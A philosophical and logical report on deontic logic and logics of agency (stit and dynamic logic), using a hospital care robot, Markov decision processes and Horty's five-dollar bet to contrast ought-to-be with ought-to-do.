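# Logics of agency, action and ought-to-do for artificial agents

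## Why does a logic of duty need a logic of action?

Deontic logic studies what follows from statements of obligation, permission and prohibition, which use words like "ought", "may" and "must not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) begins with the example that someone who must return a borrowed car by noon is not permitted to fail to return it by noon, an inference of the kind the field tries to explain. For much of its modern history, the field treated an obligation as a fact about how the world ought to be. Logics of agency and action add the agent who has the obligation and a description of what that agent can bring about. Philosophers and legal theorists developed many of these logics with people in mind. Computer scientists also wanted a logic of action, because a running program is a sequence of actions. Research on robots and software agents now draws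 on both lines of work.

Suppose a hospital ward has a care robot and a patient who needs a dose of medicine by noon. "The medicine ought to be at the bedside by noon" is an ought-to-be, which means that a state of affairs ought to hold, but no agent is responsible for it. "The robot ought to bring the medicine by noon" is an ought-to-do, which means that a particular agent ought to do something or bring about a result. As Skibra (2022) notes, moral philosophers have long been concerned with the difference between an ought that evaluates a state of affairs and an ought that requires an action, and they have given it various names.

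In ordinary talk, people switch between ought-to-be and ought-to-do without much harm, but on the ward the difference matters as soon as something goes wrong. Suppose noon passes and the patient has had no medicine. The world is not as it ought to be, but two nurses, a pharmacist and a robot were on duty, and nobody can work out from the ought-to-be which of them failed. The ought-to-be is also the same whether or not the robot could have helped; perhaps a power cut had trapped it in the basement since ten. Or suppose that a nurse, passing by chance, drops off the dose at 11:55 while the robot sits on its charger. Everything is now as it ought to be, but the robot has still not done what it ought to have done. Finally, "by noon" fixes when the medicine must be there, but not when the robot has to set off or when it becomes too late for the robot to help.

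People who work on machine ethics have taken an interest in these logics partly because of questions about blame. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) want a formal language that can unambiguously represent the parts of an agent's behaviour that bear on whether the agent deserves blame or praise for an outcome.

### Acceptable worlds, and what they leave open

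Logicians write the ought-to-be as O A, where A is any sentence. They usually interpret it using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. A world is acceptable relative to ours if everything obligatory in our world holds there. O A is true when A is true in every acceptable world. A is permissible when it is true in at least one acceptable world, and impermissible when it is true in none. The standard theory also requires that there always be at least one acceptable world, so A and not-A cannot both be obligatory, since both would have to be true in that world. Our own world need not be acceptable, so an obligation can hold here and go unmet.

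Let A be "the medicine is at the bedside by noon". The robot may bring the medicine in some acceptable worlds, a nurse in others and the patient's daughter in others still. O A is true regardless of who brings it in each world, so it does not identify the robot as the one who must act.

The obvious repair is to put the robot inside A, and read "the robot ought to bring the medicine" as "it ought to be that the robot brings the medicine". Most deontic logicians after the early 1950s did something like this. Bartha (2002), in *Agency and Deontic Logic*, a review of John Horty's book of the same name, says they did so because the possible-worlds account of the ought-to-be was clear and ready to use, and because the two phrasings looked equivalent. Horty had already argued, in *Agency and obligation* (1996), that they are not. However, Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic*, point out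 that a logic whose operators apply to whole sentences can still be a logic of the ought-to-do if the sentences are about actions.

Even someone who accepts the repair still needs an account of the words "the robot brings it about that". Hilpinen and McNamara show why with the case of a valet, Jeeves, who must neither bring it about that his employer's teeth are brushed nor bring it about that they are not, because it is none of his business. The care robot could have the same kind of duty. If A is now "the patient swallows the pill", and the decision is hers, the robot must not force the pill on her or hide it.

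Suppose a designer has only one operator, O, and reads it as "the robot has a duty to bring it about that". The closest the designer can come is to deny both duties: ¬O A and ¬O ¬A, where ¬ means "not". These formulas are also true of a robot that may do whatever it likes, forcing and hiding included. What the designer needs is a negation between the duty and the deed:

- O ¬(the robot brings it about that A)
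- O ¬(the robot brings it about that ¬A)

We can write this only if "brings it about that" has a symbol separate from O, and we then have to work out the logic of that symbol.

Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, made the same point about inference. Logicians had long asked whether a duty to do something is also a duty to do whatever follows from it. Belnap thought this question was badly posed until we know what follows from an action sentence. If someone sees to it that an injured man gets a bandage, it follows that a man is injured, but not that the person who bandaged him saw to it that he was injured. Belnap concluded that obligations, permissions and prohibitions must always apply to action sentences, and he suspected that there is no such thing as an ought-to-be. The case for a logic of agency does not depend on this strong view. A ward manager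 who says that medicine ought to arrive on time seems to be saying something intelligible, even though the statement does not give anyone in particular a task.

### Moments and histories

A possible world in the simple picture above is already complete, so it doesn't mark the point at which the robot could still have made a difference. The logic of agency therefore usually uses branching time, in which moments form a tree. Each moment has exactly one past but may have many possible futures. A history is a complete path through the tree, representing one full course of events.

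At moment m in a small example tree, it is 11:00, the robot is in the pharmacy next to its charger, and the medicine is ready. Five histories pass through m.

| History | What happens after 11:00 | Medicine there by noon? |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | The robot takes the long corridor and arrives at 11:50 | Yes |
| h2 | The robot takes the lift, which works, and arrives at 11:40 | Yes |
| h3 | The robot takes the lift, which stalls, and arrives at 12:20 | No |
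| h4 | The robot stays on its charger and a nurse brings the dose at 11:55 | Yes |
| h5 | The robot stays on its charger and nobody comes | No |

Whether the sentence "the medicine will be there by noon" is true at 11:00 depends on which future comes about. So logicians evaluate a sentence at a pair consisting of a moment and a history through it. The sentence about noon is true at m/h1 and false at m/h3. A sentence about the past, such as "the doctor prescribed the medicine this morning", has the same truth value at m on all five histories. A sentence that is true at a moment on every history through that moment is settled there, and nothing anyone does from then on can change it.

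The tree also shows what an agent can control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009), an agent usually cannot make one particular future actual, but it can act so that some futures stop being possible. Its options at a moment therefore divide the histories into sets, and these sets are its choices. At m the robot has three: the corridor, which leaves only h1; the lift, which leaves h2 and h3; and staying put, which leaves h4 and h5. Only the corridor guarantees that the medicine is there by noon. If the robot takes the lift and the lift works, the medicine arrives, but the robot's choice did not guarantee it. Whether the robot still "saw to it" that the medicine arrived is a question for the theory of agency.

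The robot's choices also depend on the time. On h4, at 11:50, the robot is still in the pharmacy and the corridor takes fifty minutes, so it has no choice left that gets the medicine to the bedside by noon, even though the medicine will be there.

### The robot as a learning agent

Engineers who train a robot by trial and error usually describe its situation with another model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state might be "in the pharmacy, medicine in the tray, 11:00". For each state and action, the transition probabilities give the chance of ending up in each possible next state. The reward is a number that the agent receives for a step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent learns by searching for a policy with a high expected total reward, in which later rewards often count for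 less than earlier ones.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Rewards in the standard model are restricted in the same way. For noon to make a difference, the state has to include the time of day.

Some invented numbers show how this connects with the two kinds of ought. Say the designer gives 10 points if the medicine is at the bedside by noon. The corridor costs 3 points in battery wear, the lift costs 1 and staying put costs nothing. The lift stalls one time in ten, and a nurse steps in for an idle robot nine times in ten. The expected rewards are then:

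- corridor: 10 − 3 = 7
- lift: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8
- staying put: 0.9 × 10 = 9

The policy with the highest expected reward is to sit on the charger. The designer has attached the reward to a state of affairs, so it is in effect a numerical ought-to-be, and it likewise doesn't specify who should act. If the designer rewards only deliveries that the robot makes itself, the expected reward for staying put drops to 0 and taking the lift has the highest, at 8. But the lift is still not the choice that guarantees the delivery. Maximising expected reward is different from fulfilling a duty, so a designer who wants the robot to fulfil a duty has to specify that duty.

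We can unroll an MDP into a tree, even though the robot may return to a state it has left. We start from the 11:00 state, draw a branch for each action and each next state it might lead to, and repeat from there. Each point in the tree stands for the whole record of states and actions up to then, so a state that the robot can reach by two routes appears twice. The complete paths are histories, and the actions available at a point divide the paths through it into sets, just as choices do in the tree of moments. The unrolled MDP has the same shape as that tree but adds probabilities and rewards, so it makes sense to ask about a learning agent the questions that philosophers ask about agents in branching time.

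### Where the two traditions came from

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded modern deontic logic with his 1951 paper *Deontic Logic* (reprinted 1956). He begins by asking what sort of thing can be obligatory, and answers that acts can. By an act he means a type, such as theft or smoking, not an individual theft. He takes permission as basic. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if its negation is forbidden. In "O A" ("A is obligatory"), A is the name of an act. One therefore cannot write "if A, then B is obligatory", because "if" has to be followed by a sentence, and the name of an act is not a sentence.

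Letters stood for acts in von Wright's 1951 notation, which was inconvenient, and logicians soon let them stand for sentences instead. Hilpinen and McNamara trace this change to Arthur Prior's work of 1955. It let deontic logic use the existing tools of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, and it produced the possible-worlds reading of O, but it also removed acts from the notation. Von Wright's version had acts but no symbol for the agent, so neither version could properly express the ought-to-do.

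In 1957 the Swedish logician Stig Kanger reintroduced the agent with the formula "Ought(Y sees to it that F(X, Y))". He was interested in rights. If the robot ought to see to it that the patient gets her medicine, she has a claim against the robot. Placing negations at different points in the formula, or changing who acts, gives other legal relations. Hilpinen and McNamara report that Kanger and Kanger found in 1966 exactly 26 consistent combinations of such relations between two parties over a single state of affairs.

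The formula lacked an account of when "Y sees to it that" is true. Belnap credits the first explicit account to Brian Chellas, who proposed in 1969 that an agent sees to it that A when A is true in all the worlds under the control of that agent, or responsive to its actions. Several logicians proposed variations, but Belnap complained that nobody had made clear what "under the control of" means. Lennart Åqvist suggested in the 1970s thinking of agency in terms of game trees, and Franz von Kutschera had worked out most of the remaining ideas by 1986. In 1988 Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced stit, short for "seeing to it that", in which an agent's control consists of its choices in branching time.

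Chellas was impressed by Belnap and Perloff's theory, but he thought it departed less from earlier work than they supposed. Chellas (1992), in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*, restated the theory in terms of his own models. One difference he found was that his 1969 account lets a state of affairs recur at another time or in another history, whereas each moment in Belnap and Perloff's tree occurs only once. The states of an MDP differ in much the same way from the points of the tree produced by unrolling it.

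Dynamic logic has a separate origin in computer science, where researchers in the 1960s wanted to prove that programs do what their programmers intend. C. A. R. Hoare's notation {P} S {Q} means that if P holds before the program S runs, Q holds when it finishes. Dynamic logic grew out of this work, and people realised only afterwards that it was a kind of modal logic. Krister Segerberg carried the approach into philosophy from 1980 on. Belnap left it out of his history of the subject, partly because he did not know it well and partly because it covered action only in a wide sense that includes programs and starter motors.

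Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action theories*, use the example of a computer to contrast two families of logics of action. "I bring it about that the computer is on" is about a result, and stit logic handles sentences of this form. "I bring it about that the computer is on by pushing the power button" also gives the means, which requires dynamic logic, where actions have names and can be joined into longer ones. Both families have their own theories of duty. John-Jules Meyer built his on dynamic logic, and Horty built his on stit.

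For the ward robot, the choice between stit and dynamic logic is partly practical. Stit easily expresses an instruction to have the medicine at the bedside by noon, because only the result matters. "Do not use the lift during a fire alarm" forbids a particular action, whatever its result. Dynamic logic can forbid that action by name, but stit would need a result to stand in for it, perhaps that the robot is inside the lift, and that result might not cover the same cases.

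## What does it mean to see to it that something happens?

In stit logic, an agent sees to a result only if its choice guarantees that result, whatever chance and other agents do. If a ward robot delivers medicine by noon using a lift that could have stalled, it has not seen to it that the medicine arrived by noon. It would have done so by taking the corridor, because that choice guaranteed the delivery.

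### The model

A stit model starts with the tree of moments and histories already described, which never branches towards the past. H(m) is the set of histories that pass through moment m.

The model also has a set of agents and a function called Choice. For each agent α and moment m, Choice(α, m) is a partition of H(m), which divides the histories through m into non-empty sets, with each history in exactly one set. These sets are α's choices at m. Choice(α, m, h) is the choice that contains the history h, so it represents what α does at m if h is the actual history. Finally, the model specifies at which moment-history pairs each atomic sentence is true.

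An agent can have just one choice at a moment, as a robot with a flat battery does, and that choice then contains every history. Belnap thought that most of us might be in this position most of the time, and that we certainly are when asleep.

One of the two constraints on choice is called "no choice between undivided histories". Two histories are undivided at a moment m if they share some later moment, and no agent can then have a choice at m that contains one but not the other. Suppose the lift either stalls or keeps going at 11:15. The history in which it stalls and the history in which it keeps going do not separate until then, so the robot cannot choose between them at 11:00.

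The other constraint is independence of agents. For any selection of one available choice per agent at m, at least one history must belong to all the selected choices. This prevents one agent's choice from taking away an option that another agent has at the same moment. In *Session 9*, a set of course notes on stit from Ruhr University Bochum, Tim sees to it that he dances with Tom. If Tom could see to it at the same moment that he does not dance with Tim, no history would belong to both agents' choices. Independence also prevents two agents from having the same set of choices, unless each has only one. Otherwise the two agents could pick different choices from that set, and no history would belong to both.

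### Three operators

The operators are true or false at a moment-history pair m/h:

- □A, "A is settled", is true at m/h when A is true at m on every history through m. ◇A, "A is possible", is true when A is true at m on at least one of them.
- [α cstit: A] is true at m/h when A is true at m on every history in Choice(α, m, h).
- [α dstit: A] is true at m/h when [α cstit: A] is true there and A is false at m on at least one history through m.

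The "c" in cstit stands for Chellas, although his original operator did not assume that agents are independent. The "d" in dstit stands for "deliberative". *In the realm of agents* (Belnap and Perloff) credits dstit to von Kutschera and, independently, to Horty. *The deliberative stit* (Horty and Belnap, 1995) develops the operator and uses it to analyse refraining, ability and obligation.

If it is settled that it will rain by noon, then [α cstit: it will rain by noon] is true for every agent, since no choice contains a history in which it stays dry until noon. This sounds absurd as a statement about what people do, and the extra condition in dstit, ¬□A, excludes such cases. Each operator can be defined using the other: [α dstit: A] is equivalent to [α cstit: A] ∧ ¬□A, and [α cstit: A] is equivalent to [α dstit: A] ∨ □A. Logicians often work with cstit because its logic is simpler, even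 when dstit is closer to what they mean.

Belnap and Perloff's original 1988 operator, the achievement stit, applies at the time of the result rather than the time of the choice. It is true when an earlier choice by the agent guaranteed that A would hold now, and it was not already settled when the agent chose that A would hold now.

### A robot and a nurse

At a new moment m, a robot r and a nurse n each have two choices. The robot can deliver the dose by the corridor or stay in the pharmacy. The nurse can go to the patient's bedside or stay with someone else. The patient needs the nurse's help to take the medicine. There are four histories, one for each combination of choices, so independence holds. B is "the dose will be at the bedside by noon", G is "the patient will have taken the dose by noon", and P is "the doctor prescribed the dose this morning".

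| History | Robot | Nurse | B | G | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | delivers | goes to the bedside | true | true | true |
| g2 | delivers | remains elsewhere | true | false | true |
| g3 | stays | goes to the bedside | false | false | true |
| g4 | stays | remains elsewhere | false | false | true |

The robot's choices are {g1, g2} and {g3, g4}, and the nurse's are {g1, g3} and {g2, g4}. This is enough to work out where each formula is true:

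| Formula | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [r dstit: B] | true | true | false | false |
| [n dstit: B] | false | false | false | false |
| [r dstit: G] | false | false | false | false |
| [r dstit: ¬G] | false | false | true | true |
| [n dstit: ¬G] | false | true | false | true |
| [r cstit: P] | true | true | true | true |
| [r dstit: P] | false | false | false | false |

On g1 the patient takes the dose, but neither agent has seen to it. The robot's choice also contains g2, where the nurse isn't there to help, and the nurse's choice also contains g3, where there is nothing to give. Only the two choices together guarantee G, which is why there are also stit operators for groups. Preventing G is easier, since either agent can do it alone. On g4 the robot and the nurse each see to it that the patient does not take the dose by noon.

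### Refraining

[n dstit: B] is false on all four histories, but it would be odd to accuse the nurse of refraining from getting the dose to the bedside. She had no choice that would have guaranteed it. Refraining therefore needs more than the absence of an action, and the Bochum notes consider two ways to express it:

- ¬[α dstit: A] ∧ ◇[α dstit: A]: the agent does not see to it that A, but could have.
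- [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: A]]: the agent sees to it that it does not see to it that A.

The two formulas are equivalent. Whether [α dstit: A] is true depends only on which choice α makes and on what is possible at m, so its truth value is the same on every history within a given choice. If α does not see to it that A, then α's choice guarantees that α does not see to it that A. The second formula's only other requirement is that [α dstit: A] be true on some history through m, and the first formula requires this too. In the example, the robot refrains from seeing to it that B on g3 and g4.

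On g3 the robot also sees to it that G is false, but it does not refrain from seeing to it that G, because it could not have seen to it that G. Someone investigating the missed dose could correctly say that the robot prevented the patient from taking it, but not that the robot refrained from making sure that she took it.

With dstit, an agent that can see to it that A can also refrain from doing so, because A must be false on some history, and on that history the agent makes a choice that does not guarantee A. This does not carry over to the achievement stit. Belnap described a case in which an agent sees to it that A, but its only alternative would not have guaranteed that it refrained, because it might have had another opportunity to see to it that A after making that choice.

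### Axioms and complexity

An agent can't control which of the histories in a choice comes about, and "in the same choice" is an equivalence relation. This makes cstit an S5 operator, so it obeys the laws of the standard logic of necessity. If [α cstit: A] is true, then A and [α cstit: [α cstit: A]] are also true. If [α cstit: A] is false, then [α cstit: ¬[α cstit: A]] is true. Because of this last law, we can't replace dstit with cstit in the second formula for refraining. Every failure to act would then count as refraining, even the nurse's.

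Cstit is closed under logical consequence, so an agent that sees to it that A also sees to it that B whenever B follows from A. This fails for dstit. On g1, [r dstit: B ∧ P] is true because the robot guarantees the conjunction and the conjunction is false on g3. P follows from B ∧ P, but [r dstit: P] is false because the prescription was already settled. Belnap's case of the bandaged man has the same structure.

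Ming Xu found a complete set of axioms for the language with □ and cstit but no temporal operators. They are:

- the S5 laws for □ and for each agent's cstit
- □A → [α cstit: A]
- (◇[α cstit: A] ∧ ◇[β cstit: B]) → ◇([α cstit: A] ∧ [β cstit: B]), for different agents α and β, with corresponding axioms for larger numbers of agents

The system has two rules of proof: from A and A → B we can infer B, and if A is a theorem then so is □A. Xu proved that a formula is provable in this system exactly when it is true at every moment-history pair of every stit model. The last axiom expresses independence. The formula ◇[α cstit: A] on its left-hand side is also the usual stit formula for saying that α is able to see to it that A.

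Independence implies that if α and β are different agents, [α cstit: [β cstit: A]] is equivalent to □A. Suppose that [α cstit: [β cstit: A]] is true on h, and take any other history h′ through the same moment. By independence, some history is both in α's choice on h and in β's choice on h′. On that history [β cstit: A] is true, so A is true throughout β's choice, including on h′. Since h′ could be any history, A is settled. Conversely, if A is settled, it is true whatever α and β choose, so [α cstit: [β cstit: A]] is true.

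So one agent cannot make another do anything at the same moment, unless the result was going to happen anyway. With dstit, "α sees to it that β sees to it that A" is a contradiction. Herzig and colleagues accept that this may conflict with common sense but point out that it fits well with game theory, where players also choose independently. An agent can still affect what others can choose later. If the robot locks the medicine cupboard at 11:00, a nurse without a key will have no choice at 11:05 that gets the medicine out.

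*Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) uses this equivalence to simplify Xu's system. With at least two agents, □A can be defined as [β cstit: [α cstit: A]], so □ is no longer needed as a separate symbol.

They also worked out how hard it is to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning true somewhere in some model. For one agent the problem is NP-complete, like satisfiability in ordinary propositional logic. A satisfiable formula has a model whose size is at most quadratic in the formula's length, so a candidate model is easy to check. For two or more agents the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Here a satisfiable formula of length k has a model with at most 2^k points.

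The lower bound comes from an older logic, S5 × S5, which Maarten Marx had already shown to be NEXPTIME-hard. S5 × S5 is the logic of grids like the one for the robot and the nurse, and the choices of any two agents form such a grid, with one agent's choices as rows and the other's as columns. The similarity doesn't extend to three agents, since S5 × S5 × S5 is undecidable but stit logic with three individual agents is still decidable.

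The same complexity results hold for dstit, though Balbiani and colleagues needed an extra step to prove them. Replacing [α dstit: A] with its definition repeats A, so a formula with many nested operators can grow exponentially. They avoided this by giving each part of the formula its own new atomic sentence.

A logic can be decidable without having a usable reasoning program. Lyon and van Berkel's *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) presents a proof-search algorithm that always stops and returns either a proof of the formula or a model in which it fails. The algorithm handles obligations as well as choices, but like Xu's system it has no temporal operators, so it can replace trees with simpler models made of points and relations between them. Rong and Ding's *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) covers both obligations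 and time, which advances in separate steps. They proved that their logic is complete and decidable, and used it to formalise legal concepts such as a duty that persists over time.

### What stit leaves out

As the ban on using the lift during a fire alarm showed, stit can forbid an action only by forbidding a result that stands in for it. Belnap and Perloff left actions out on purpose. They avoided treating actions as things and said as little as possible about intention, which lets stit bypass a long philosophical dispute about what an action is.

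A stit model also doesn't show when an agent is doing the same thing on two occasions. A choice is a set of histories through one moment, so speaking to a patient at 11:00 and speaking to her at 11:05 are just different sets. Some later versions of stit label choices with action types to deal with this.

A more serious problem is that stit's test for agency is too strict for many ordinary claims about causation. Suppose the robot drives into a trolley, and a glass falls off and breaks. Glasses sometimes survive a fall, so the robot's choice did not guarantee that this one would break. By the definitions above, the robot did not see to it that the glass broke. But most people would say that the robot broke it, and we usually care about this kind of claim when something has gone wrong.

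It is hard to find a weaker condition that gives the right answers. We might say that the robot is responsible if the glass broke and would not have broken on any other choice. This excuses the robot if one of its alternatives was to reverse into the trolley, since that could have broken the glass too. Or we might require only that the glass might not have broken if the robot had chosen differently. But then, if the robot takes a patient out to the garden and it rains, the robot is responsible for the rain. The weather was uncertain whatever the robot did, so it might not have rained if the robot had stayed indoors.

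Canavotto (2020), in *Where Responsibility Takes You*, responds by adding causal notions to stit. Her models specify types of action, their expected results and which actions oppose which others. She then defines responsibility using tests from the study of causation, including the but-for test (would the result have happened without the action?) and the NESS test (was the action a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result?). This seems the right direction, but whoever builds the model has to supply the extra information, because a tree and a partition of its histories do not determine what result to expect from an action.

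Stit handles some causal cases well. Suppose two nurses press separate emergency stop buttons at the same moment, and either button is enough to stop the machine. In stit, each nurse sees to it that the machine stops, which sounds right, whereas under the but-for test neither nurse caused it to stop.

### Two robots at a narrow door

Herzig and colleagues describe two agents at a door too narrow for both to enter at once. Suppose they are a care robot and a cleaning robot, and each can either go through or stay. There are three possible histories: the care robot goes through, the cleaning robot goes through, or both stay. There is no history in which both go through, so independence fails and this isn't a stit model.

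Herzig and colleagues suggest that independence is more plausible for choosing or trying than for acting. Both robots can try to go through, even if they can't both succeed. We can redraw the example so that each robot either tries or does not, and both get stuck if both try. The example then has four histories, and independence holds.

However, redrawing the model changes what the care robot sees to. Consider the history in which the care robot goes through while the cleaning robot stays where it is. Under the definition of dstit, the care robot in the original model with three histories sees to it that the care robot gets through. It also sees to it that the cleaning robot sees to it that it stays. Neither is true in the model with four histories, because the care robot chose only to try and might have got stuck. In both models the care robot sees to it that the cleaning robot stays, because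 the cleaning robot cannot get through if the care robot is trying to.

Both ways of drawing the situation seem reasonable, and we could add more detail, such as each robot's speed. There is no obvious point at which a model is detailed enough. This matters when using stit to assign responsibility, because the verdict can depend on a modelling decision made before anyone asks who was responsible.

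In *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic*, Broersen and Meyer (2014) call independence the central axiom of stit theory and interpret it as freedom of choice, which they distinguish from freedom of will and freedom of action. On this reading, the narrow door is not a counterexample, because it limits what the robots can do but not what they can choose. The drawback of this defence is that the more we treat choices as attempts, the fewer results an agent sees to.

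Independence requires that every combination of the agents' choices at a moment be possible, which the narrow door calls into question. Belnap called this the "Something Happens" condition, but some combination is possible even without it, because every history through a moment lies in one choice of each agent. Logics of "bringing it about" in the tradition of Kanger do not assume independence, so they can describe one agent making another act. We could also drop it from stit, but then the argument that one agent cannot make another act at the same moment would fail, and we would again need □ as a separate symbol.

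## Is "she ought to do it" the same as "it ought to be that she does it"?

Stit logic adds the symbol for agency that the ought-to-be operator lacked, so we can now write out the obvious repair from the start of the report. "α ought to see to it that A" becomes O[α cstit: A], or "it ought to be that α sees to it that A". Horty calls this the Meinong-Chisholm analysis, after Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm. Chisholm proposed a definition of this form in 1964. If the analysis is right, deontic logic needs only one kind of ought. Horty's main argument against it uses an example about a five-dollar bet.

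### How the reduction works

To test the formula, we need to know when O A is true in branching time. EASSS's *Logics of agency* (2018), a set of slides from a summer school on agent systems, gives Horty's method. Each history has a number that measures how good it is. If finitely many histories pass through a moment m, O A is true at m when A is true on all the best ones. If there are infinitely many, there may be no best one, so the general rule is that O A is true when A holds on some history through m and on every history through m that is at least as good. In both cases, O A has the same truth value on every history through m.

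The reduction is attractive partly because it needs no new operator and has sensible logical consequences. If O[α cstit: A] is true, then so are O A and ◇[α cstit: A], which means that agents never have a duty to guarantee something they cannot guarantee.

The reduction also separates sentences that look alike. "Albert ought to win the medal" may mean that he deserves it, or that he should set about winning it. In an example from *Session 10* (2019), part of the Bochum course notes, Albert can either do his best or settle for less. Doing his best leads either to the medal (worth 8) or to a good performance without it (worth 5), while settling for less is worth 2. He wins on the best history, so it ought to be that he wins. But he cannot guarantee a win, so it is false that he ought to see to it that he wins. He ought instead to see to it that he does his best.

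Horty's example of Karen and the horse is harder. Karen has $10,000 and wants a horse priced at $15,000. She can offer what she has, which the owner may accept or refuse, or she can throw the money away. In the best history, the owner accepts and she becomes $10,000 poorer, so it ought to be that she becomes $10,000 poorer. She can also see to it that she does, by throwing the money away. Under the reduction, she still has no duty to make herself poorer, because in the best history she only makes an offer, which the owner might have refused. So O A and ◇[α cstit: A] do not together imply O[α cstit: A].

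Belnap's view that obligations always apply to action sentences is compatible with the reduction but doesn't favor it over Horty's operator. Under what he and his co-authors call the restricted complement thesis, the complement of an "ought", an order or a statement of intention must be an agentive, a sentence saying that an agent does something. They add that we lose nothing by always writing agentives as stit sentences. Both O[α cstit: A] and Horty's ⊙[α cstit: A] satisfy the thesis, because it restricts only what comes after the ought. The reduction also claims that the O in front is the ordinary ought-to-be.

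### A five-dollar bet

A woman has five dollars. If she bets it, she ends up with either ten dollars or nothing, and if she refrains, she keeps the five, so three histories pass through the moment of choice. The first column of numbers gives the money she has at the end of each history, which we take as that history's value. The other two columns are variations.

| History | What happens | Original bet | Larger loss | Nothing to gain |
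|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | She gambles and wins | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| k2 | She gambles and loses | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| k3 | She refrains | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Let G be "she gambles". In the original bet, her choice on k1 is {k1, k2}, and G is true on both histories, so [α cstit: G] is true on k1. Since k1 is the only best history, O[α cstit: G] is true, and according to the reduction she ought to gamble.

This is hard to accept, because she cannot choose k1 itself. She can choose {k3} or {k1, k2}, and if she chooses {k1, k2}, whether k1 or k2 results is a matter of chance. Under Horty's dominance ought, which compares whole choices, she has no duty here to gamble or to refrain.

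The problem remains even when the bet is clearly bad. The original bet is fair at even odds, and some people would take it. *Session 10* makes the loss worth −20, as in the second column. At even odds, gambling is now worth −5 on average and refraining is worth 5, but k1 is still the best history, so the reduction still gives her a duty to gamble. This is true however large or likely we make the loss.

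The definition of O gives O[α cstit: G] the same truth value on all three histories, so even on k2, where she loses everything, it is true that she ought to have gambled. The verdict therefore cannot be defended as a hindsight claim that she ought to gamble if she is going to win.

The care robot has a similar problem. With the rewards used earlier, its five histories are worth 7, 9, −1, 10 and 0. In the best one, the robot stays on its charger and a nurse happens to bring the dose. The reduction therefore implies that the robot ought to stay on its charger, even if a nurse would step in only one time in a hundred.

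### Would a different ranking help?

Adjusting the values for dislike of risk does not change the reduction's result, because the reduction uses only the order of the histories, and that order stays the same. Ten dollars may not be twice as good as five, and economists often model dislike of risk with something like the square root of the money. In the original bet, this gives values of about 3.16 for k1, 0 for k2 and 2.24 for k3. At even odds, gambling is now worth 1.58 on average, so someone maximising expected value would refrain.

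EASSS points out that a change that does alter the order can remove the duty to gamble without creating a duty to refrain. In the third column, a winning bet only returns the stake, so k1 and k3 are equally good. She gambles on k1 and refrains on k3, so she has neither a duty to gamble nor a duty to refrain. Yet gambling can only lose her money, and we would expect a theory of what she ought to do to imply that she ought not to gamble.

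We could instead give every history the average value of the choice that contains it. If she wins the original bet one time in four, k1 and k2 are each worth 2.5 and k3 is worth 5. The reduction now implies that she ought to refrain, which seems right. But the new values also make it false that it ought to be that she ends up with ten dollars. This was true under the old values, and it is a sensible ought-to-be, since ending up with ten dollars is the best thing that could happen to her.

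This ranking also makes the stit operator redundant inside O. If all the histories within each of her choices have the same value, the best histories make up one or more complete choices. A is then true on all the best histories exactly when every best choice guarantees A, so O A and O[α cstit: A] are equivalent. The ranking already determines what she ought to do, and we had to compare her choices to construct it.

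### Keeping one "ought" and several rankings

A defender can give up the assumption that there is only one ranking. Bronfman and Dowell (2014), in *The Language of Reasons and Ought*, draw this reply from the work of the linguist Angelika Kratzer. In Kratzer's theory, "ought" always applies to a whole sentence, and the context supplies both a set of possible worlds and a ranking of them. The ranking may follow an impartial ideal when we are assessing how things turn out, or how well a person acts when we are advising them. Bronfman and Dowell can therefore accept that it ought to be that the woman wins ten dollars without accepting that she ought to gamble.

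The reply works, but it gives up much of what Chisholm claimed, because "she ought to do it" and "it ought to be that she does it" can now differ in truth value when each has its own ranking. And before we can use a ranking by how well she acts, we have to decide whether gambling counts as acting well, which is what we wanted to learn from the theory.

Giving each agent a separate ranking of histories does not solve the gambler's problem, because the ranking by money was already hers. Separate rankings do help with other cases, though, and Bronfman and Dowell use them to answer one from the philosopher John Broome. Father Murphy has a duty to baptise everyone in the parish, including Colleen, but Colleen ought to see to it that a holier priest baptises her instead. No history fulfils both duties, so the reduction cannot allow both with a single ranking. The conflict disappears if we rank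 histories by Murphy's duties in one sentence and by Colleen's in the other.

The baptism is also a poor test of the reduction within stit logic. Because of independence, Murphy and Colleen cannot both be able to guarantee what they ought to. Any stit theory in which duties require ability therefore rules out one of the duties, whether or not it accepts the reduction.

Another defence is to keep one ranking but change the logic of O. In the standard logic, if it ought to be that she gambles and wins, it follows that it ought to be that she gambles. Some philosophers reject such inferences because of Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a book but would probably never finish the review. Many people agree that he ought to accept and write the review, but not that he ought to accept. Bronfman and Dowell describe Fabrizio Cariani's proposal for blocking the inference, which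 says that someone ought to do a thing only if all the best options are ways of doing it and no way of doing it falls below a cut-off.

If we apply this rule to the histories in the original bet, with the cut-off between 0 and 5, gambling and losing falls below the cut-off, so there is no duty to gamble. In the third column, however, k1 is still among the best histories, so there is still no duty to refrain. Bronfman and Dowell, who want to keep the inference, object that the rule also makes it false that Procrastinate ought to decline, even though he will almost certainly not write the review.

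### Does English have two oughts?

Some philosophers think the reduction also gets the meaning of the English word "ought" wrong. Peter Geach wrote in 1982 (quoted by Skibra) that "obligation essentially relates to an agent, it is somebody's obligation". He wanted to return to something like von Wright's first system, in which O applies to kinds of action.

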